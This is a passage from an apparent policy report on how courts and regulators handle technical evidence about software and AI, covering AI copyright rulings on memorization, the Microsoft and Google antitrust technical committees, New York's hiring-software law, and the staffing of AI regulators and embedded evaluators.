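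| Alcotest | The special master and the court | At first only test results, later the source code | One firm for each side | Expert review and the programmer's testimony |
| Toyota, NHTSA's inquiry | The regulator, partly | Source code, designs and cars | NASA | NHTSA found no electronic cause |
| Toyota, *Bookout* | The jury | Source code | The plaintiffs' experts | A verdict, then a settlement |

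Horizon supports the idea best, because lay decision-makers reached opposite conclusions about the same system. Misra's trial suggests that having an opponent challenge the software is not enough if the opponent can't see the records. But in 2019 the sub-postmasters had other advantages besides access. They had money from a litigation funder, and their judge, Fraser, usually sat in the Technology and Construction Court, where judges regularly hear technical disputes. A judge with less practice might have struggled to follow the dispute over 29 alleged bugs.

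In the Alcotest case, the opponents forced the review, but its most important discoveries came from the maker's side. The maker's expert found the memory error, and its programmer revealed the fuel-cell adjustment. An expert with a reason to look for faults may still miss some, and questioning the programmers can be as useful as reading their code.

The decision-maker's skill also matters when experts disagree about how serious a weakness is. In New Jersey, the drivers' expert criticized the Alcotest's heavy use of global variables, which are stored values that many parts of a program can change, and the court treated this as a complaint about style. Barr made the same criticism of Toyota's code, and the jury found against Toyota. Barr tied his criticisms to a particular way that throttle control could fail, whereas the drivers' expert had thousands of complaints and could not show that most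 of them affected a reading. That difference may justify the different results, but a lay court could also dismiss a dangerous weakness as bad style because nobody has yet found what triggers it.

The dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars is the clearest evidence that giving experts the code doesn't always settle whether software is at fault. Capable engineers had access to the code, and later so did determined opponents of the company, but the two groups reached different conclusions. They disagreed partly because the reported failures were so rare. A technician can test a breath analyser against a known sample as often as necessary, but NASA estimated that drivers reported unintended acceleration only about once in every 1.4 billion miles, so no affordable road test could rule out a software cause. More detailed onboard records might have helped settle the dispute more than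 additional expertise would have.

Three famous disputes are also a biased sample, because cases in which an opponent studied the code for months and found nothing rarely become well known.

### Paying for the opponent

This kind of examination is expensive. The sub-postmasters settled their case for £57.75 million in December 2019, but most of the money went to their lawyers and funders.

A later New Jersey case collapsed over the cost of experts. When the state replaced the Alcotest with a newer model, the 9510, it asked the Supreme Court for a single ruling on the new machine's reliability. In May 2023 the court took up the case of one driver, Colleen Cunningham, appointed a judge to hear the evidence, and put many other drunk-driving cases on hold. New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2025) recounts what followed. Cunningham argued that she should not have to pay for experts in a case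 that would affect drivers across the state. The state replied that paying for them would give it a say in its opponent's strategy. The court refused to make the state pay, and the public defender's office decided that Cunningham did not qualify for help.

After more than two years, Cunningham withdrew her challenge. Some lawyers suggested that the court hire its own experts or continue without a named defendant, but the court thought neither idea workable and dismissed the case in December 2025. Prosecutors can again rely on the new machine in the cases that were on hold, although the court never ruled on whether the machine is reliable. Individual drivers may still challenge it if they can afford an expert.

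## How have courts decided technical questions about AI models?

The disputes over Horizon, the Alcotest and Toyota's throttles were about code that people had written. The first major copyright cases about AI models are partly about weights, which nobody wrote and which can't be read like rules. Judges have still coped better than one might expect, often because the two sides agreed on how the technology worked or because the judge could assume the disputed fact and decide the case on the law.

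The question that has best tested courts so far is whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a London judge ruled that an image generator did not, and a week later a Munich court ruled that a chatbot did. The results differed mainly because the claimants brought different evidence and made different legal claims.

### How a model memorizes a work

During training, one photograph or song among billions usually has only a slight effect on a model's weights, because the other examples change them in different ways. But if the same work appears many times in the training data, or is very different from the rest of it, the model may learn to reproduce it almost exactly. Engineers call this memorization and usually try to avoid it. The model doesn't store the work as a separate file, so examiners typically check for memorization by prompting the model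 to reproduce the work.

A language model's probabilities can also reveal that it has memorized a text. The model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Suppose a verse is 100 tokens long and the model chooses at random according to those probabilities. If it gives each correct token a probability of 50%, its chance of producing the whole verse is less than one in a million trillion trillion. If it gives each one 99%, the chance is about 37%.

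### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) explains that Getty dropped much of its case before judgment. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and its claim about the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples.

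Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". The rule covers imported articles that would have infringed copyright if someone had made them in the UK. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs, but argued that this made no difference because the developers had copied the photographs to produce the weights.

Getty called Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, as its expert, and Stability called Thomas Brox, a professor at Freiburg. Brox had created a network design that Stable Diffusion uses, and had worked part-time for Amazon Web Services, which supplied computers for the training. The experts still agreed on almost everything. When Mrs Justice Joanna Smith asked them to list their remaining disagreements, their list mostly recorded further agreement. She also asked them for a joint primer on the technology.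 They finished it shortly before the trial ended, and she drew on it in her judgment. Getty complained that Brox had not seen some relevant evidence. Smith agreed that his instructions were deficient, but found his answers under cross-examination sound.

Brox gave the court a calculation that a judge without technical training can follow. One training dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, about 64,000 times as much as the 3.44-gigabyte file that holds the weights of the early versions. If the dataset holds five billion images, as its name (LAION-5B) suggests, the file has less than one byte for each image, and one byte is about the space needed to store a single letter.

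The calculation shows that the model cannot store every image, but the model could still store a few. At the dataset's average image size, a thousand images would take up about 1.3% of the model file. The experts agreed that a network can memorize some examples while learning general patterns from the rest, and that Stable Diffusion could produce near-identical copies of some training images. But Getty did not claim that the model had memorized any of its photographs, and no evidence showed that it had.

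Smith then had to decide, as a matter of law, whether something can be an infringing copy if its makers used copies to produce it but it has never contained one. In an earlier case, the judge had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held a copyright work. Smith ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy, even briefly, so the claim failed. The lawyers had offered her analogies for the model, but each was so controversial that she ignored them all and relied on the agreed facts. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim, because some generated images carried its watermarks.

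In a short High Court of Justice ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith let Getty appeal on the copyright point, which she called "a pure question of law". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA told the court that ChatGPT repeated large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI answered that its models do not store specific training data, and that their weights only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset.

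The Munich court treated ChatGPT's nearly identical output as evidence that the model had memorized the lyrics, according to the law firm Peterka Partners. The court also noted that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Understanding the probabilities takes some technical knowledge, but anyone can compare a song lyric with a chatbot's answer. An expert may still need to confirm that the chatbot did not look the lyrics up online.

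OpenAI's argument about patterns failed. According to the law firm CMS, the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. It was enough that the model could produce them in recognizable form. OpenAI also relied on a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, writes that the court applied this exception to the copying needed to assemble training data, but not to training the model itself. OpenAI could appeal the ruling.

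### Different facts, law or understanding?

The same Munich court ruled against the AI music generation company Suno in July 2026. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the case concerned six well-known German songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter, adds that the court considered research on extracting training data from models. It compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognizable picture or song.

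The Freelance overstates the conflict when it concludes that this "directly contradicted" the *Getty* ruling. Smith accepted that models can memorize training data. Getty had not tried to prove that the model in that case had memorized its photographs, whereas GEMA could show lyrics coming out of ChatGPT. With similar evidence, Smith might have found that the model contained copies.

The law also differed, because Smith was interpreting a rule about imported articles while the Munich court was deciding what counts as reproduction. British law defines copying to include storing a work electronically "in any medium", so a photographer who could prove memorization might win in London, though Smith did not need to decide that.

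The two courts may still have understood the technology slightly differently. Smith described the weights as the product of patterns learned in training, as if that meant they couldn't be a copy, while the Munich court treated a sufficiently exact pattern as a copy. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticizes the German ruling as an example of "law and technology talking past each other" and argues that it stretches the meaning of reproduction much too far. But this disagreement is largely about what the law should protect. An engineer can measure how accurately a model repeats a lyric, but can't determine how accurate the repetition must be to count legally as a copy.

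According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's top court has suggested holding Google responsible when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. If the court agrees, judges could sometimes decide a case by reading the model's answers, without examining its weights.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on whether it was fair use for a company to train a language model on books without the authors' permission.

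In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup, who had handled *Oracle v. Google*, described how Anthropic copied the books, cleaned up the text, split it into tokens and trained its models on the result. The authors who sued said the finished models kept compressed copies of their books, but did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Alsup assumed the models did keep such copies and still ruled that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled against Anthropic over the more than seven million pirated books it had downloaded to build a permanent library. That question depended on where the books came from and why the company kept them, not on how a neural network works. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

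In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests by Meta's expert, who had used prompts designed to extract memorized text. The expert could not get any version of Meta's Llama model to produce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, which Chhabria thought was too little to matter.

Judge Chhabria's main concern was that AI could flood the market with competing books and reduce sales of the originals. He thought this argument would often defeat a fair use defence, but the authors suing Meta had offered almost no evidence for it, so Meta won. He stressed that his ruling did not mean Meta's training was lawful, only that these authors had made the wrong arguments. Judge Alsup had rejected the same concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. The judges disagreed about economics and the purpose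 of copyright, but hardly at all about how training works.

| Case | How the court dealt with memorization | What decided the main copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Getty* | Experts agreed that it could happen; nobody claimed it had happened to Getty's photographs | Whether an "infringing copy" must have contained a copy at some point |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers | Whether text that a model can reproduce from its weights counts as a copy |
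| *Bartz* | Assumed that it had happened | The purpose of the training, and the source of the books |
| *Kadrey* | Relied on tests that extracted about 50 words at most | The authors' lack of evidence about harm to the market |

US appeals courts have not yet resolved the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria. In September 2026 one appeals court upheld a win for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross, a former rival in legal research, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. But the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

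### Inspecting training data and chat logs

The judges in *Getty*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* ruled without a neutral expert. In lawsuits against OpenAI, access to evidence has been the harder problem, and the courts have mostly let the parties' own experts inspect it under strict conditions. In 2024 a group of authors agreed to examine training data at OpenAI's office, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not copy the data.

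Inspection is less independent when the company being inspected controls the computers. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines OpenAI provided. OpenAI's engineers then erased some of the search results. The newspaper said it had no reason to think this was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspaper had requested. A neutral expert running the machines could have prevented this dispute.

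In January 2026, in the same litigation, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the conversations itself and produce only those involving the claimants' work. A full sample is more useful because working out how often ChatGPT repeats news articles requires also counting the conversations in which it doesn't. To see this, a judge needs to understand sampling but not how neural networks work.

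### Guidance for judges

US judges can also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish. Its fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, added guides to computer science and AI. Such guides can teach a judge what training data is and why a system may do worse on cases unlike those in its tests, but they will be less help in deciding whether a particular expert's test was good enough. Parts of them will also become outdated quickly, though questions such as "which version did you test?" should remain useful.

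The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 deals with a different problem, which arises when a party uses a computer's conclusions as evidence. Under Rule 702, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on enough facts, and come from reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by submitting an AI system's output without an expert to vouch for it. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) gives the rule-makers' example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

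Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same requirements as a human expert's testimony. An earlier draft, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted "basic scientific instruments". The party offering the AI report would have to show that the system was reliable, which is nearly the opposite of the English presumption that a computer was working correctly.

Critics object to the proposed rule for different reasons. The American Bar Association thinks the existing rules on experts already cover AI evidence, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation complains that the word "machine" is so vague that it would cover an ordinary computer printout (WLF, 2026). The law professor Andrea Roth has suggested the narrower phrase "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details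 To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others fear that the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without a human expert. Roth replies that "the status quo already allows this".

Roth's reply is persuasive, but in practice a judge can hardly find an AI system's methods reliable if nobody in court can explain them. The party offering the report would probably have to bring an expert anyway, and this may be the rule's most useful effect.

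Any version of the proposed rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The advisory committee on evidence discussed the public comments in May 2026, and in June its parent committee sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio reported plans for a small conference on the draft in the fall. Until a rule takes effect, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI evidence.

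### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, a Claims Journal report from that month. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

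Much of this case would need no technical knowledge. The judge may first have to decide whether the nonprofits can sue, since California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Whether it is "unfair" to keep building something you have called dangerous is a legal and moral question. So is whether a court should order a halt or leave that to legislators. A judge can also compare what the executives said with their companies' internal documents. The companies could win on one of these points before anyone explains how a model works.

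If the case gets further, the technical questions will be much harder than those about memorization. The court might need to know what the next models will be able to do, whether the companies' tests would reveal dangerous behaviour in time, and whether their safeguards would hold. GEMA could show the Munich court a lyric and a matching answer, but nobody can run a similar test on a model that does not exist yet. The executives' warnings are some evidence, because they seem to run against the companies' interest in selling the product, but they show what the executives believed rather than how likely a disaster is. Many of the experts who could estimate that likelihood have ties to the industry, and they disagree widely.

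Even if experts agreed that a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the judge would still have to decide whether the law allows a company to take that chance. The judge would also have to specify which models an order covered, perhaps by the amount of computing power used to train them. Engineers could advise on which models a given limit would cover and how easily a developer could get around it.

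## What technical staff does it take to check that a company complies?

Checking that a company complies with a court order or a law often goes on for years, and the technical skill it takes depends on what the company has to do. Microsoft had to explain parts of Windows to its competitors, and a committee with a staff of about 40 spent years testing the explanations. New York City only has to check that employers publish certain reports about their hiring software, which takes little engineering, but it still did this badly.

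### The Microsoft technical committee

In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by obstructing the Netscape browser. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly then approved a settlement between Microsoft, the Department of Justice and several states. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) created a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year could join only if both sides agreed, and members could not work for Microsoft or a competitor for two years after leaving.

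Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it a permanent office on its campus in Redmond. Members could question employees, copy documents, use any system the employees could use, and study the source code. They also handled complaints from other companies and reported to the plaintiffs every six months.

The committee could not order Microsoft to do anything. If Microsoft rejected one of the committee's proposals, the plaintiffs had to ask the judge for an order. They could not use the committee's findings as evidence or call its members as witnesses. They could use its work only to decide what evidence to collect themselves. This rule kept some useful testimony from the judge, but it probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk.

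Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the committee existed "to assist the government in enforcing the decree", so it was not neutral in the way a court-appointed expert is. Some states refused to join the settlement and won a nearly identical judgment of their own. Instead of setting up a second committee, they hired a technical consultant, who ended up working closely with the existing one.

### How the committee made a vague duty measurable

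Microsoft's hardest duty was to "make available," on reasonable terms, the communications protocols, or rules, that Windows computers use to exchange information with servers. This was meant to let other companies' server software work with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. The judgment did not specify how thoroughly Microsoft had to explain the protocols.

Page and Childers (2007), in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*, report that ten Microsoft technical writers had produced more than 5,000 pages of documentation by August 2002. A lawyer could confirm that the pages existed and that the licence fee was reasonable, and the government's first objections were about the licence. But only someone who tried to build software from the documentation could find out whether it was good enough to use.

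In 2004 the committee introduced a 40-page standard for the documentation and began hiring software and network engineers to test it, as follows:

1. An engineer took one protocol and tried to write a small working program from the documentation.
2. If the documentation was wrong, incomplete or unclear, the engineer reported an issue to Microsoft.
3. Microsoft had seven, 17 or 32 days to resolve the issue, depending on its importance.
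4. The committee counted the issues it had reported and those Microsoft had resolved, and the plaintiffs gave the judge the totals.

By February 2006 the committee had reported more than 1,000 issues and Microsoft had resolved only 300. A judge who had never written a program could see from these two numbers that the documentation was not ready.

The committee also developed tools to test the Windows Vista operating system and Internet Explorer 7 before their release, according to Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust Remedy*. It installed software at Microsoft's facilities to compare real network traffic with what the company had disclosed.

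Part of the difficulty was that Microsoft did not fully understand its own system. It had never properly documented many of the protocols, and some of the engineers who knew them had left. The committee had to work out how parts of the software behaved, and Microsoft sometimes adopted the committee's explanations unchanged. By 2006 the project had grown larger than anyone had planned. That year Robert Muglia, a senior vice president, decided that fixing issues one at a time had failed and that Microsoft should rewrite much of the documentation.

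| | At or near the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members and staff | 4 | 40 (August 2006) |
| Microsoft staff working on the documentation | 10 | 210 (May 2006), then about 750 (June 2008) |
| Pages of documentation | More than 5,000 | More than 25,000 |

The judgment was due to expire in November 2007. In 2006 the parties extended the duty to share protocols by two years, and the Department of Justice gained the option to request three more. The last provisions expired in May 2011, when the plaintiffs considered the remaining problems resolved, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends* (2011).

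### Did the Microsoft committee succeed?

Arnao and colleagues consider the committee a success and credit its access to Microsoft's offices, employees and code. Much of their account comes from an article co-written by Ron Schnell, who ran the committee's daily work from 2005 to 2011, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Making Big Tech Antitrust Remedies Stick Beyond the Courtroom*. Schnell knew the work well, but he was also judging his own performance.

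Page and Childers are much more critical. They complain of "Kafkaesque, ever-shifting specifications" and compare the committee to a special prosecutor with one target and an unlimited budget. By June 2007 only 29 companies had taken the main licences, and only 13 had released products that used the protocols. None of the products seemed likely to threaten Windows. Microsoft invited licensees to an event where its engineers would help test their software, and two came. Page and Childers think most software companies did not need the protocols, because they had other ways to connect to Windows.

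If they are right, the committee was good at checking the documentation, but the documentation's accuracy mattered less than the court had hoped. The committee's engineers could find every error in the documentation without learning whether anybody wanted to use it. The government surveyed companies that had turned down a licence only after the judgment was in force. An earlier survey would have needed hardly any engineering and might have saved years of work.

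The committee's numbers were also less objective than they looked. An issue might be a serious error or a spelling mistake, and in some cases the committee's engineer may have misunderstood a correct explanation. More testing also tends to find more issues, even if the documentation is improving. A judge with a long list of issues therefore needs to know how serious they are and how much testing the engineers did.

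In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly responded to the delay by extending most of the judgment's other provisions by two years. Some of the states had asked for this, but the federal government opposed it. She found that Microsoft had been "overwhelmingly cooperative" but had still not produced documentation that was "certifiably complete, accurate, and useable", about five years after it was due. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, argue that this standard demanded something close to perfection, whereas a commercial company would have stopped when its customers could do their work. The committee could count the remaining errors, but the judge had to decide how many the law should tolerate.

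### The Google search committee

Google now has a similar committee with a wider job. Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in online search and in the text advertisements beside search results. His final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to share parts of its search index and data about its users' searches with approved competitors, and to supply them with search results and advertisements.

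| | Microsoft committee | Google committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Required expertise | Software design and programming | Some combination of software engineering, information retrieval, AI, economics, behavioural science, and data privacy and security |
| Who chose them | The plaintiffs and Microsoft chose one each, and those two chose the third | The Justice Department, a group of states and Google chose one each, and those three chose the other two |
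| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
| Ban on later work for the company or its competitors | Two years | One year |
| Planned length of the judgment | Five years | Six years |

The data-sharing duty shows why programmers alone would not be enough. Search records can reveal an illness or a plan to leave a job. Google can remove identifying details before sharing them, but the more it removes, the less a competitor can learn from the records. A privacy specialist can estimate the risk that someone will identify a user, and a search engineer can estimate how much the remaining data would improve a competitor's results. An economist can assess whether that improvement is enough to help the competitor win customers.

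According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*, the Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the committee. The states chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose John Abowd, an economist at Cornell. These three then selected Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor who studies online advertising auctions, and CJ Saretto, the chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom.

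Arnao and colleagues advise the committee to hire people with hands-on engineering experience, because Google will sometimes argue that a change is technically impossible. They also want measurable targets. For example, the committee could run the same kinds of search on Google's site and a competitor's, and compare how long the ads take to arrive. If ads consistently arrive more slowly on the competitor's site, Google would have to explain why.

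They expect Google to resist through product design rather than open refusal, and cite its record in Europe. After a European Commission decision about Android phones, Google let users choose a search engine from a list but made the other search companies bid for places on it. The auction favoured the companies that earned the most from each installation, not necessarily the ones users wanted. Google changed the design two years later. The flaw was in the auction's rules, so an economist could have found it without reading any code. The report's contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in strict enforcement against Google, but this does not make the example wrong.

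### A slow start

Google's committee spent much of its first months on contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes negotiations from January to March over the members' services, confidentiality and indemnity (Google's promise to cover their costs if they are sued over their work). The first three members could not start properly until 30 March. Five weeks later they had set up a legal entity, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and begun to plan a budget, but they still had no signed agreement on access to Google's source code.

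The committee's members sent Google their first invoices on 8 April and confirmed on 28 April that the money had arrived, which is not a long wait. The plaintiffs and Google were still discussing how much detail future requests for money should contain and how much notice Google should get before the committee hired someone. A company that funds its own monitor can slow the monitor down by querying every expense, which is why Arnao and colleagues recommend a fixed annual budget.

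The sharpest dispute was about transparency. Companies that want Google's data have to show the committee their business plans and security arrangements. The Justice Department wanted Google to see only the confidential information that appeared in the committee's final recommendations. A DuckDuckGo executive warned against giving Google a "seat at the table". Google replied that it could not fairly contest a recommendation without seeing the evidence for it. Both concerns are reasonable, and Google's resembles that of litigants who never learn what a technical adviser told the judge. In June, Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee, according to May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

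The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed on 14 August, says the parties had agreed to propose that nobody could force the committee's staff to testify about their work, a protection the members already had. The parties had not yet settled indemnity. The committee's lawyer had sent a proposal covering members and staff on 13 August, and the parties asked for two more weeks to discuss it.

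They had also agreed on how to apply the one-year ban on working for Google's competitors. The judgment defines competitors to include any company that offers a generative AI product in the United States. The proposed list includes Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and SpaceXAI. The ban covers staff as well as members. It gives engineers less reason to please a future employer, but it also rules out most of an AI specialist's obvious employers for a year, which may make it hard to recruit the people the committee needs most. Anyone who wants an exception for a listed company would have to persuade the judge.

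In May the plaintiffs expected competitors to start receiving data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Mehta had allowed about a year of the judgment's six-year term for setting up the committee, so this was not far behind his plan.

### What the judge still decides

The committee advises and investigates, and the plaintiffs decide many practical matters. After consulting the committee, they decide which competitors qualify for Google's data and what privacy safeguards Google must apply. They also approve the committee's staff and budget.

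Mehta appoints the members and sets how often Google must share data about its users. The plaintiffs and the committee must submit standard licences to him. He also settles disputes about confidential information, decides whether Google has broken the order, and can strengthen it if competition does not recover. He has refused to suspend the order while Google appeals, although the company can ask again before any competitor gets access.

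For most of these decisions, Mehta needs to understand the consequences of a technical choice but does not need to be able to make it himself. To decide how often Google should share data, for example, he has to know how quickly old search data loses its value, but not how to build the system that delivers the data.

### New York City's law on hiring software

In New York City, a general consumer and labour agency has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, can seek fines of up to $1,500 per violation. It also enforces rules on matters such as paid sick leave and debt collection.

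*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, examined the department's work. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations.

A shortage of engineers does not seem to explain the difference. Much of this review is checking whether a company's website has an audit summary and a notice, whether the audit is recent, and whether the required figures are there. A careful official with a checklist could do that. The department would need technical help to decide whether an auditor had calculated the figures correctly, or how much a complicated hiring system influenced the employer's decisions. The city's technology office could lend it specialists for such questions.

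Complaint handling was a separate failure. The department relied on complaints to find violations but received only two in the law's first two years. When the comptroller's auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Better training for helpline staff could fix the misrouting. Even then, few rejected applicants would complain, because they usually can't tell whether software was involved.

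The third problem is in the law itself, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider has no way to check.

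For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer with no report may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that its tool was not covered. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing report did not show whether the employer had complied.

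A team like Microsoft's committee would have needed similar powers to solve this problem. The committee's engineers could go into the company and see how the software worked, whereas a New York official looking at a website cannot see how a manager uses a score. A cheap improvement would be to require every employer that uses such a tool, even one that thinks it is exempt, to declare it and explain in writing how the score affects decisions. An official without technical training could then check the explanation against the rules and refer difficult cases to a specialist.

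### Where AI regulators get their experts

Governments have begun to hire AI specialists. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, request access to source code and seek fines. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers. The office can also borrow officials from national governments, which normally keep paying their salaries.

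The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They can alert the Office if they think a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The panel gives the Office access to experts in more fields than it could afford to cover with its own staff. But part-time members cannot follow one company's work every day, as the Microsoft committee did.

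The UK AI Security Institute is mainly a research and testing body. It has no legal power to block a model and has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation for early access. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, and it had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what a leading AI company can pay an experienced researcher. It has still attracted well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented AI debate and previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

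The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it has been a much smaller operation. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000. A law on staff exchanges lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, which may keep paying them. The law does not cover staff from ordinary companies, which avoids one conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who have built the largest models.

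Staff numbers are a poor measure of what these bodies can do. The British institute could have excellent engineers and still learn little about a model if its developer declined to share it. The AI Office has stronger legal powers but has to spread its staff over many companies. Microsoft's committee had 40 people for one company and one main task, and still needed years.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

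Some American proposals would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three plans from members of Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also station evaluators in the companies. It had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside the leading developers, outside testing, and government power to block risky training.

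The main argument for placing evaluators inside the company is that they could see a model earlier. An outside tester usually sees it shortly before release, in the version the developer provides, and by then the developer may have used it in its own work for months. An evaluator in the building could watch training as it happens, read unpublished test results, and ask the engineers what worries them. Microsoft's committee worked this way when it tested Windows before each release.

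David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Critics who use the term this way usually fear that leading companies will shape rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Congress could reduce this danger by applying the rules only to developers that spend very large sums on training.

Evaluators could also lose their independence after they arrive. People who share an office with engineers, depend on them for explanations and may want to work with them later can start to see problems the way the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long each can stay at one plant. Frequent rotation would be more disruptive at an AI company, because an evaluator may need months to learn its systems, which keep changing. A ban on later employment like the one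 in the Google case would also help, but governments would have to pay evaluators enough to make up for it.

The Microsoft committee is modest evidence that people can work inside a company, at the company's expense, without going easy on it. The committee's critics accused it of asking for too much. But the plaintiffs approved its staff, and other software companies had a commercial reason to complain if it missed something. An evaluator who overlooks a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may have no such critic, because nobody outside the company has seen the model. A second team that tests the same model separately and reports to a different official could partly make up for the lack of outside critics.

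## What must someone understand to rely on an AI audit?

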